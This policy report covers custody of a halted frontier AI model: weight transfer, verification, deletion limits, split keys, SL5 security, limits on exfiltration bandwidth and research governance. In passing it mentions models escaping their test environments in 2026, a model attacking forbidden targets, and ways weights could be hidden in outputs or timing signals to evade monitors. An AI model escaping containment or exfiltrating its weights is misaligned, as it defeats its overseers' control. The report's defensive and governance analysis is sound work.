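A 10-gigabit-per-second network connection could carry 4 terabytes in about 53 minutes. Sending drives by courier is slower but probably safer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard written with security staff from leading developers, requires large transfers between the most protected areas to travel on encrypted physical media. It treats whether long-distance network links can be secured against a capable state as an open question. The decryption key should travel separately, so that anyone who steals the drives cannot read them.

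A US government laboratory has already received a leading model in much this way. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes the model as a shared resource for scientists at Los Alamos and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia nuclear laboratories. That May, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI representatives arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the internet. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3 for national security research.

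The installation shows that a public laboratory can receive a model and run it on an isolated machine within about four months of an agreement. Taking custody of a halted model would be harder. OpenAI was a willing partner, already sold o3 to the public and kept its own copy, so nobody had to search for other copies. The laboratory also wanted to use the model rather than investigate it.

Vox reports that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research, but that the laboratory soon moved it to the secure network for weapons work, which cut off several other projects. A custody agreement would need a purpose limit that ruled out such a change. Outsiders also can't easily judge how well Los Alamos guards the weights. One reader commenting on *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a LessWrong post about the Vox article, expected most of the relevant information to be classified.

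### Checking that the right model arrived

The custodian should treat the developer's files as untrusted. Files in some common checkpoint formats can run hidden programs when opened, so accepting a format that contains only numbers is safer. After checking the files' fingerprints, the custodian gives the model a fixed set of prompts and compares its responses with records that the developer or an outside tester made before the halt.

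The best comparison is between the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. The text it produces is less reliable for this, because models usually choose words partly at random. Even the probabilities will differ slightly between chips that round numbers differently, so the parties need to agree in advance how much difference to allow.

The custodian should also repeat the test that set off the trigger, with enough runs for the behaviour to reappear. Suppose the original model attacked a forbidden target in 10% of runs. The right model would still have about a 12% chance of showing no attacks in 20 runs. In 100 runs, that chance falls to about 0.003%. If the behaviour doesn't reappear, the custodian may have the wrong model, or may have left out a tool or an instruction that the developer used in the original test. The developer's engineers are most likely to spot such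 an omission, so they should be present.

The developer should delete its own files only after the custodian has confirmed that the delivered model works. If the developer deleted them earlier, a damaged drive could destroy the only evidence of what caused the halt.

### Backups, offspring and memory

Companies back up important files automatically, often at a second site and sometimes on drives or tapes kept disconnected from any computer. Deleting the main file leaves the backups intact. If the developer encrypted them, it can make them unreadable by destroying the key. This is quicker than finding every backup, but it works only if nobody has copied the key.

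Many developers train and run models on cloud companies' computers. A cloud company may keep automatic copies that the developer cannot see, so the custodian needs the company's own records and a signed statement that it has deleted its copies. If a developer has already offered a model through several cloud companies, its copies will be much harder to track down than those of a model that never left the building where it was trained.

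Smaller models trained on the halted model's outputs may have acquired the skill that caused the halt. Their weights are completely different from the halted model's, so comparing files will not find them. The custodian has to rely on the developer's training records, and there could be many to search if employees used the model for months before the trigger. A sensible approach would be to test each of these smaller models for the dangerous skill and take custody only of those that have it.

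Even a perfect search would leave the developer's staff knowing how they built the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by the US research institute RAND, points out that this kind of know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise, rather than held in one digital file as weights are. An outsider can pick up some of it from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND counts 44 ways in which an attacker could obtain it. Exclusive custody can therefore delay a developer that wants to rebuild the model, but only a restriction on training can stop it.

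### Why nobody can prove deletion

A developer can show an inspector an empty drive but cannot show that it never copied the contents. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) illustrates this by comparing a safe with an encrypted file. Someone who returns a locked safe unopened no longer has what is inside, but someone who returns an encrypted file may have kept a copy that can be decrypted if the key ever becomes available. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) notes that cryptography therefore cannot enforce a duty to delete data under privacy law against a company determined to cheat.

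Both papers propose using quantum physics to get around the problem. It is generally impossible to copy an unknown quantum state, so a recipient of information encoded in such states can prove that it has destroyed them. Researchers are still developing these methods, and *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) starts from the same premise that it is impossible to prove the deletion of ordinary data. The methods would not help with a halted model, because the developer trained it on ordinary computers and has had ordinary copies from the beginning.

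According to *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022), a single machine can prove that it has securely erased its data if the inspector can assume a limit on the machine's memory. In the simplest version, the inspector sends enough random data to fill the entire memory and then asks for it back. A machine with no spare storage can answer correctly only by overwriting what it held before. This test is useful for a server that the developer will keep using, but it cannot detect copies stored elsewhere.

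### What an audit can establish

Auditors may find copies the developer forgot by comparing its list with storage records, purchase records, access logs and cloud bills, and by interviewing staff. Suppose a developer has 120 files, as in the earlier example of 40 checkpoints at three sites, and auditors have a 99% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the auditors have a 30% chance of finding them all. With a 99.9% chance for each file, that rises to 89%. Both estimates are too high if someone is hiding a file.

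Newer methods would monitor activity after the audit begins. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world and recording hashes of all the data that passes through. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. The design also aims to block hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of data packets. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. If the design works, it could show that no copy of the model left through those cables after the taps were installed, but a developer could have sent a copy out earlier or carried one out by hand.

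Auditors would also have to recognise a disguised model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a data centre's operator could encode real models or data in inputs and outputs that look harmless. A search for files of the right size and format would miss anything hidden this way.

Another approach is to look for hidden copies that are running. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes tests that give a chip timed puzzles and measure how quickly it can reach its memory. The results indicate whether the chip is already busy with a large job, which could reveal that a supposedly idle cluster is running a model. The tests do not identify the model, and the paper emphasises that they are not cryptographic proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also discusses chips that lose some functions unless they regularly report their activity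 and receive a confirmation. This feature could make a hidden copy harder to use, but only on chips that have it.

Together these methods raise the chance of finding a concealed copy (q in the earlier penalty calculation), but they cannot raise it to 100%. An auditor can honestly sign, at most, a statement that a thorough search found no other copies.

A developer might offer to keep its copy but remove the dangerous knowledge from it, a process called unlearning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges current techniques insufficient and estimates that adequate ones are one to five years away. It adds that unlearning may be intractable for advanced models, because useful and dangerous knowledge may overlap. Until adequate techniques exist, a custodian should treat a copy that has undergone unlearning as a residual copy.

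### A key in three parts

Split-key control can prevent any one organisation from unlocking the stored model. For example, the developer, a national AI institute and an international body could each hold a share of the key, and any two of them could unlock the files together. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting keys this way in 1979.

Suppose the key is 42. A program picks a random number, say 17, and adds it to the key once to make the developer's share, twice for the institute's and three times for the international body's. The shares are 59, 76 and 93. If the developer and the institute cooperate, they subtract 59 from 76 to get 17, then subtract 17 from 59 to recover the key. The other two pairs can do a similar calculation. A single share is useless on its own, because any key could produce it with a different random number. Real systems use keys of up to 78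 digits and arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed limit, so that the size of a share gives no hint about the key.

The arrangement protects against both theft and loss. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of having its share stolen, the chance that a thief gets at least two is about 0.7%. If one holder accidentally destroys its share, the other two can still open the files.

The risks are not independent, however, if one government can obtain two of the shares. The US government runs CAISI and might be able to compel an American developer to give up its share. It could then unlock the model without the international body. The parties could instead require the international body's share every time, plus one of the other two. That would give the body a veto, but the body could use it to block all research, and the model would be permanently lost if the body lost its share. Two rival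 states might prefer that risk to letting either open the files alone.

Split-key control also doesn't cover copies made before encryption, so a developer that still has one can run it without anyone's permission. Whoever creates the key could secretly keep all of it, so each party should send witnesses and inspect the device that generates the shares.

### After the model is unlocked

Chips have to work on decrypted weights, so once two holders have unlocked the model and researchers are running it, a technician who controls the machine may be able to copy the weights without a key. A holder that regrets its decision can refuse to unlock the model next time, but it cannot recall a copy. The key also does not limit what researchers ask the model to do.

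Confidential computing could narrow this gap. The chip decrypts the weights internally, runs only approved software, and hides its memory from the rest of the machine. Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs are not built to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations into one that leaks data. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the security work that still needs doing by importance, placing confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

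A custodian therefore has to control the room as well as the key. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires weights to be kept in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines inside a larger network that has no outside connections. At least two authorised people must be present at all times in the areas containing these enclaves. The standard forbids windows and wireless devices there, and requires shielding to block radio signals that might reveal what the computers are doing.

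The most useful protection may be a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At 1 megabit per second, a thief would need about 370 days to send out 4 terabytes of weights, yet the same connection could carry roughly 20,000 words of test results every second. The custodian should set the limit with compression in mind, because a version compressed to half a byte per parameter would take up 1 terabyte and could leave in about 93 days. A thief might also hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking those answers to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

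These precautions would slow research. Under the draft standard, every program that touches the weights must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs, and researchers cannot write and try out code inside the enclave. Someone studying the model's internals, who might normally try dozens of small variations in an afternoon, would have to prepare and submit each one. Recordings of the model's internal calculations can also be far too large for the outgoing connection, so researchers would have to analyse them inside the enclave and export only the results.

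The draft does not yet include measures aimed specifically at models that try to escape or sabotage their surroundings, although many of its defences against spies would help. A custodian can't postpone these measures, because models got out of their test environments more than once in 2026. *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, holding OpenAI's management responsible for the best-known case. By the same logic, the managers of a public laboratory would be responsible for a model that escaped from it.

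### Security against spies and criminals

The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, whose 2024 RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels.

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level attackers |
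| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable state-level attackers |

A halted model with Astra's hacking skills would interest every major intelligence agency, so its custodian should aim for SL5. Probably no developer has reached that level yet. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no company met even SL3. Security has probably improved since, but Thiergart and colleagues are working to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. In their draft, they assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, though a well-executed theft might never become public.

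Governments can vet staff more thoroughly than companies can, and they have secure buildings and encryption equipment that private firms can't normally buy. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is sufficient for SL5. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that it may be impossible to protect weights from determined states without government help. But the vetting systems, buildings and equipment belong mainly to defence and intelligence agencies, and a national AI institute would have to borrow them. An international body would find this even harder, because its foreign scientists might not qualify for the host country's security clearance.

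Even the best-equipped agencies can lose secrets. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The following month, criminals used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. In June, the NotPetya attack also used EternalBlue and caused billions of dollars in damage. The NSA has never publicly explained how it lost the tools.

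In a separate case, investigators found in 2016 that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home about 50 terabytes of data over two decades. That is more than twelve times the size of the model in the example. Prosecutors did not charge Martin with supplying the Shadow Brokers.

A leaked model could be worse than leaked hacking tools. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw used by EternalBlue, a leaked hacking tool, a month before the tool became public, and organisations that installed the fix were safe from that method of attack. A model that can find new flaws would keep finding them after each fix.

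### Money, staff and chips

In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) of the US think tank Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and argues that this is too little even to assess models systematically before release. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. Taking custody of a halted model would add to CAISI's workload. The European Commission's AI Office, whose evaluation unit is also small, would struggle to run a secure facility around the clock.

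A custodian could afford the computing power to run one copy of the model. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, 50 chips can hold the 4 terabytes of weights, and 100 would leave room for the calculations. At an illustrative rental price of $3 per chip per hour, 100 chips would cost about $2.6 million a year. A serious investigation might run many copies at once or retrain the model several times. Using 1,000 chips would cost about $26 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget. These prices are for ordinary data centres, where a custodian could not safely rent space.

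Some public computers are large enough to hold a model of this size. Venado could do so easily, with 2,560 Grace Hopper chips that each combine a processor with an AI accelerator. But Venado already has users, and Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for o3 was overwhelming from the start. A custodian would need guaranteed time on such a machine, or it might wait months while the developer's training remained paused.

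No national AI institute appears ready to take custody of a halted frontier model on its own. The most realistic arrangement in the United States would be for a nuclear laboratory to guard the model and provide the computers, CAISI to manage the research, and the developer to lend engineers. This would combine the necessary skills, but it would also give custody to an organisation that works mainly on weapons. Thiergart and colleagues stress that the buildings and secure hardware at such a site take years to plan.

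The quality of that site affects whether exclusive custody is worth attempting. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the model from the developer and a 2% chance of stealing it from the custodian. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 6.9% when both hold a copy and 2% when the custodian has the only one. Exclusive custody is safer if the search for other copies succeeds and the custodian is more secure than the developer. If the custodian is less secure, it would be better to leave the model where it is and send the researchers there.

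## Who decides what research is done

Somebody has to set the research agenda for a halted model, even if a nuclear laboratory guards it, CAISI manages the work and the developer lends engineers. This means deciding which questions researchers ask, who may work on the model, which projects get computing time, when to stop a project, and who owns the results. Different bodies can make these decisions, but a body that makes one of them can often block what the others decide. For example, a custodian could let outside scientists choose every question and then give their projects no computing time.

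Computing time has already affected who can use a dangerous model. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. Officials were concerned about security and also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

Whoever owns the research results decides who may read, publish and use them. A finding about why a model misbehaved could help every developer avoid the same problem, but only if the owner shares it.

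### Four ways to set the agenda

| Decision | Institute's director | Scientific board | Member governments with vetoes | Shared direction with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which questions | Director chooses, under a minister | Board ranks proposals | Only those no member opposes | Custodian and developer agree a list |
| Who may work on the model | Director, after security vetting | Board judges merit, and security staff vet | Members nominate staff, and others may object | Both sides supply staff |
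| Computing time | Director | Board, by rank | A fixed share for each member | By negotiation |
| Who can stop a project | Director or minister | Board, or its chair in an emergency | Any member | Either side |
| Who owns the results | The government | Researchers, who publish after a security review | All members | Custodian owns findings, and developer keeps its trade secrets |

Governments will probably favour giving control to the institute's director, because a minister then knows whom to hold responsible. S. 2938 does something similar by placing its evaluation programme under the Energy Secretary. A director can approve an urgent test in an afternoon and stop a dangerous one immediately, but will find it hard to refuse a minister who can dismiss them.

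CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), shows how weak a director's position can be. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre hired a director in April 2026 and that the administration fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of CAISI's parent agency became acting director. The centre still had no permanent director in November, and two former officials said that staff now reported informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let officials alter or mute the centre's findings, while supporters think it could bring more prominence and money.

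Scientists tend to prefer that a board of their peers choose the research. The US Department of Energy already uses expert review to allocate up to 60% of the time on its largest open-science supercomputers through its INCITE programme, and laboratory directors keep a smaller share for urgent or exploratory work. Boards handle emergencies badly, however. INCITE selects projects once a year, and a board that met that rarely might not have met at all in the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release. Conflicts of interest would also be common, because many of the people qualified to judge a proposal have worked for the developer or one of its rivals.

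Rival states are likely to insist on vetoes, as the US and China would have under MIRI's draft treaty. A veto protects each member from experiments that could harm it, but vetoes can also block much of the laboratory's work. If each member independently objected to 10% of projects, 81% would go ahead with two members, but only 35% with ten. A veto is more useful for stopping experiments than for preventing them from starting. Members could approve projects by majority and let any one of them suspend a project for two weeks while the others reviewed its objection.

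Developers would prefer to share control over what research is done. Their engineers know where the relevant logs are and which explanations they have already ruled out. But a developer also wants the research to clear its model, and might steer the work towards improving its products at public expense.

### The two smallpox repositories

Dozens of laboratories held smallpox virus in the mid-1970s. In 1978 it infected Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, and she became the last person known to die of the disease. Over the next few years the World Health Organization persuaded the remaining laboratories to destroy their stocks or send them to one of two authorized repositories, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and a research institute in Moscow. By 1984 no other laboratory officially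 held the virus. Russia moved its stock to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, in 1994.

The two governments possess the virus, but WHO must approve research on it. Proposals go to a scientific subcommittee and then to WHO's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (variola is the virus's scientific name), which considers whether the work is essential. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body of member states, sets the broad purposes of the research. WHO also inspects the safety of both sites every two years and prohibits other laboratories from holding more than 20% of the virus's DNA.

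The repositories and their funders largely decide which experiments to propose, the committee screens the proposals, and the host governments control the buildings and staff. WHO can refuse approval, but it has no guards at either site, so it could not physically stop an experiment.

The purposes of the research changed over time. In the 1980s, scientists copied pieces of the virus's DNA so that they could diagnose any future outbreak without needing the live virus for comparison. In 1990, WHO's experts planned to record the virus's full genetic sequence and then destroy the stocks by the end of 1993. Scientists had the sequence by early 1994, but governments repeatedly postponed the destruction.

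By then the possible use of smallpox as a weapon had become a new reason to keep the virus. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, had described how the programme produced smallpox in large quantities, and American officials worried that other states had hidden stocks. In 1999 the Assembly let the repositories keep the virus temporarily so that scientists could develop antiviral drugs and better vaccines and study how it causes disease. In 2002 the Assembly dropped the fixed deadline for destroying the virus.

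The research contributed to two drugs, which US regulators approved in 2018 and 2021. By 2013 most of the advisory committee thought that scientists still needed live virus to develop antiviral drugs, but not vaccines or diagnostic tests. WHO's system kept a public record of what the research was for but did not hold anyone to the original purpose. That isn't necessarily a failure, since nobody in 1980 could have listed all the useful research. A custodian of a halted model would also be tempted to go beyond the original purpose, because once researchers had explained the halt they would have other good questions to ask.

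The system had more serious weaknesses. In 2004 the committee supported a plan to insert a fluorescent marker gene into the virus to speed up drug tests, and campaigners complained that its members were too close to the scientists doing the work. WHO's oversight also covered only the official stocks. According to Alibek, the Soviet military had its own supply while the Moscow institute served as a repository.

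Publishing the results also weakened the repositories' monopoly. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered from a company for about $100,000. A skilled team might be able to build smallpox from its published sequence in the same way. A custodian that explains exactly how a halted model acquired a dangerous skill could likewise help others reproduce that skill, so its researchers should not have an automatic right to publish everything.

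### The only cannabis farm for American scientists

In 1968 the US government contracted the University of Mississippi to grow cannabis for research, and the university remained the only federally licensed grower for more than 50 years. From 1974 the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) ran the contract. A scientist who wanted to give cannabis to patients needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a licence from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and a supply from NIDA. Between 1999 and 2015, privately funded studies also had to pass a separate review by the Public Health Service.

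NIDA's control of the supply affected which questions scientists could study. In the 1990s Donald Abrams, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, wanted to test whether smoking cannabis helped AIDS patients who were losing weight. NIDA refused to supply the cannabis, although no law banned research on that question. Abrams redesigned the study to ask mainly whether cannabis was safe for people taking HIV drugs, and in 1997 NIDA agreed to supply and fund it. NIDA's job was to study drug abuse, and it generally did not fund research into medical benefits.

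Researchers also had to accept whatever the farm grew. In 2017 a team at the University of Colorado Boulder found that the government's cannabis was less potent and less varied than the cannabis sold in states where it was legal. The same year, researchers testing cannabis on veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder reported mould in some of their supply. The FDA had cleared that trial in 2011, but it did not begin until 2017. The trial found no significant advantage over a placebo, and the quality of the cannabis made the result harder to interpret.

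Ending the monopoly on growing research cannabis took two decades. Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, applied to grow it in 2001. A DEA judge recommended approval in 2007, but the agency refused in 2009, partly because it considered the existing supply adequate. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013. The DEA invited applications from other growers in 2016 and began licensing them in 2021.

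The custodian of a halted model could shape research in the same way without forbidding any question. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". An institute with that mandate might give low priority to studying whether the model deceives its users, even if deception could be the reason for the halt. It might also give outside researchers a version with some abilities removed, which would mislead them as much as weak cannabis would.

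Licensing more growers was a good remedy for cannabis, but a second custodian would give thieves another place to steal the model. Giving rejected researchers a right of appeal would be safer. The custodian should publish its criteria, decide within a fixed period, and give written reasons for its decisions, which an outside panel should be able to overturn. By contrast, when the US Commerce Department let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again in June 2026, it did not specify how many there would be or how it would choose them, according to GovConWire.

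### How the NSA used Mythos

A public laboratory that studies a model's dangerous skills may come under pressure to use them. Mythos is the nearest example, although Anthropic had not halted it and supplied it willingly. In April 2026 the company limited Mythos Preview to around 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for a wider release. It gave them access through Project Glasswing, an initiative meant to help secure critical software.

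On April 19, Axios reported that the NSA, which protects US government networks and spies on foreign ones, was using Mythos. It was unclear how the agency was using it, but most other organisations with access were searching their own systems for flaws. Two days later, Axios reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that defends government networks, had no access. By July, CISA was scanning government code with Mythos, according to The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026).

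In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had sent about six engineers to the NSA to help it use the model. Other outlets summarised this report differently. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) emphasised attacks, while *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026) cautioned that it was unclear whether either the engineers or the model were taking part in hacking operations.

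Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites a later New York Times report, sourced to current and former officials, that described the NSA's use of Mythos as experimental. The agency was testing the defences of US military networks and assessing how well Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

The defensive work is better documented. An official told the Associated Press that Mythos, in tests with intelligence agencies, had found vulnerabilities in highly secure US government systems within hours, but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). None of these reports establishes that the NSA has used Mythos to attack anyone, though such an attack would probably be secret. They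 do suggest that an agency can use the same model to look for flaws in its own networks and in other countries', because the technical task is much the same.

However, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department imposed export controls in June. An official cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) explained that the agency's red teams, which attack friendly networks to test them, had been authorised to use the model only through Project Glasswing. Anthropic could switch off access because it ran the model. Outsiders could not so easily cut off a custodian that held the weights and began using them for a new purpose.

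A custodian would face considerable pressure from intelligence and defence agencies. "We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. According to Defense One, a national security directive in June had told these agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. A halted model in a government laboratory would be an obvious candidate for such access.

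### Four safeguards against drift

A purpose limit could restrict the custodian to explaining the halt, measuring the model's dangerous abilities and testing safeguards. But measuring the model's hacking ability means having it hack something. A team that discovers 50 unknown software flaws this way has done legitimate safety research, but it has also produced a list an intelligence agency would want. The limit should therefore cover the results as well as the experiments, for example by requiring the custodian to report each flaw to the software's maker before telling anyone else.

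It should also be in a statute. Procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman observes that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). The parties can renegotiate a contract in private, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

Outside auditors could compare the approved projects with logs of what researchers asked the model to do. But this would work only if the logs were complete, and an agency's own account of its work can be wrong. From 2006 a US court supervised the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and required the agency to have reasonable suspicion about a number before checking it. In 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been comparing new records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met that standard. Because the court relied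 on the government's reports, it had not discovered this itself. Kosiba has promised that humans will check whether the NSA's use of AI complies with the law, but those humans would work for the NSA.

A published project list would let outsiders notice if the research turned from safety towards attack. Officials could hide a project by omitting it or giving it a vague title, but this would be harder if the custodian also published its total computing time. Suppose it ran 1,000 chips all year, or 8.76 million chip-hours, and its published projects accounted for 7 million. Outsiders could ask about the remaining 1.76 million. They would probably miss a small project, though. With 1% of the total, officials could run a copy of the model on 100 chips for more than five weeks, which might be long enough to find many flaws.

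The US government has recently become less willing to publish. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, after reports that it had been ordered to stop. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, so publication apparently didn't stop at once. But by November, ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The administration also declined to produce key documents about its testing framework, despite reaching an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project after a freedom of information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

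The custodian could also be legally separate from intelligence agencies, with its own managers, staff and budget. But both would ultimately answer to the same government. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed in May 2026 over who should test models. The June executive order then let the NSA's director decide which models the order covers. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers may not learn the results of the NSA's assessments.

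The boundary has since become less clear. In October, President Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the administration's AI czar (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). That month, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science policy director and its national cyber director (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November, Clayton was due to take over the cyber office temporarily as well (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). If both plans go ahead, some of CAISI's leaders will answer partly to the head of US intelligence.

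Separation between civilian institutes and intelligence agencies can fail in Britain too. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts have said they got access to Mythos through AISI. Complete separation would also be impractical if a custodian needed the agencies' vetting, secure buildings and warnings about spies. The custodian could accept their guards and advice but keep their staff away from the machines that run the model.

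### An intelligence agency wants software flaws

An intelligence agency might ask the custodian to find flaws in widely used software so that the agency can protect the country's networks. A director who answers to the same government will probably agree. A scientific board is freer to refuse, but it may lack the security clearance to see why the agency considers the work urgent. If the custodian is an international body whose member states hold vetoes, a rival state would block any search that might help spies attack the rival's systems.

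The developer is not a dependable barrier either, because it may object to some state uses and assist with others. Anthropic reportedly lent engineers to the NSA in the same year it refused the Pentagon's terms.

The custodian should accept the request only if the flaws go promptly to the software's makers. An agency that wants to attack networks would lose a lot under this condition, while one that only wants to protect them would lose little beyond perhaps a few days to secure its most sensitive systems first. The NSA reportedly used the flaw behind EternalBlue for more than five years before warning Microsoft, and every organisation running the software remained exposed during that time. Even a rival state might allow the search under this condition, because its own computers would get the same fixes.

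### The developer wants to test a fix

The developer's request is easier to justify, since one purpose of custody is to find a way to resume training safely. A director could approve it quickly. A board might take months, and members with ties to a competitor would have to withdraw. A government with its own AI industry might use its veto just to delay a rival company. Shared direction would be fastest, but the developer could design a test that its fix was certain to pass.

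The developer should therefore supply the fix, and the custodian's staff should design and run the tests. They would keep some tests secret so that the developer could not train the model to pass them. They would also need enough computing time to run the tests many times. A model that still attacked forbidden targets in 3% of runs after the fix would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without an attack. Ruling out an attack rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 runs without an attack. Whoever allocates the computing time therefore limits how strong the evidence for resuming training can be.

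### A rival member state wants equal access

If a rival member of an international custodian demands equal access, its scientists might want to read the results, propose and watch experiments, or take home a copy of the weights. A director employed by the host country would be inclined to refuse all three. A scientific board could judge the visitors' qualifications but could not judge whether they were spies. If members had vetoes, the rival could block every other project until it got the access it wanted. The developer would object that the visitors might learn its trade secrets.

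The custodian could grant the first two requests and refuse the third. Each member would get the same share of computing time and the same right to have an observer in the room, but no member, including the host, would receive the weights. It would be hard to keep the weights from the host, because the host controls the building. WHO's smallpox system gives most members less. They can vote on the purposes of the research, but only the United States and Russia hold the virus.

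Equal access to results also needs an exception for discoveries that a member could use immediately as a weapon. If the model found a flaw in software that runs power stations, sending every member the details would give each a way to attack the others. The custodian should tell the software's maker first and give all members the details once a fix is available.

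## How custody ends

Custody of a halted model ends when the custodian returns the model, with or without conditions, releases it for limited uses, or destroys it. Custody can also continue. Existing proposals offer little guidance on which option to choose. S. 2938, for example, has no rule on when the Energy Department must delete a model.

### The possible outcomes

During custody, researchers will make copies of the model and train new models from it. Some of these new models will have their safeguards removed, to show the worst the model can do, and others will contain a possible fix. Whoever decides what happens to the original must also decide what happens to the copies and new models. The table suggests a workable rule for each outcome.

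| Outcome | Who decides | Evidence | Research copies | Derived models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the developer | A body independent of custodian and developer | The trigger was a false alarm, or a fix works without further restrictions | Custodian deletes them | Custodian deletes any without safeguards and hands over the rest |
| Return with conditions | The same body | The model is safe only with particular safeguards | Custodian keeps one under seal, for retesting | The conditions cover them too |
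| Limited uses | The same body, use by use | The benefits of a stated use outweigh its risks | They stay with the custodian | Users may not train models on the outputs |
| Continued custody | The same body, for a fixed term | The danger remains, or named research needs more time | Custodian keeps as few as the research needs | Custodian lists and keeps them |
| Destruction | The same body, with the government's or most members' agreement | No safeguard is adequate and no research still needs the model | Everyone deletes them | Everyone deletes those with the dangerous skill |

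Outright return is appropriate after a false alarm, but only if researchers can explain why the original test gave the wrong result. If the developer deposited one copy and kept another, the custodian deletes the deposited copy and the halt on the developer's copy ends. If the government took the only copy and paid compensation for permanent custody, the developer should repay part of the money when it gets the model back.

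A conditional return is likely to be more common, because a model may be safe with some users and safeguards but not with others. The custodian could use its sealed copy to check later whether the developer had altered the model.

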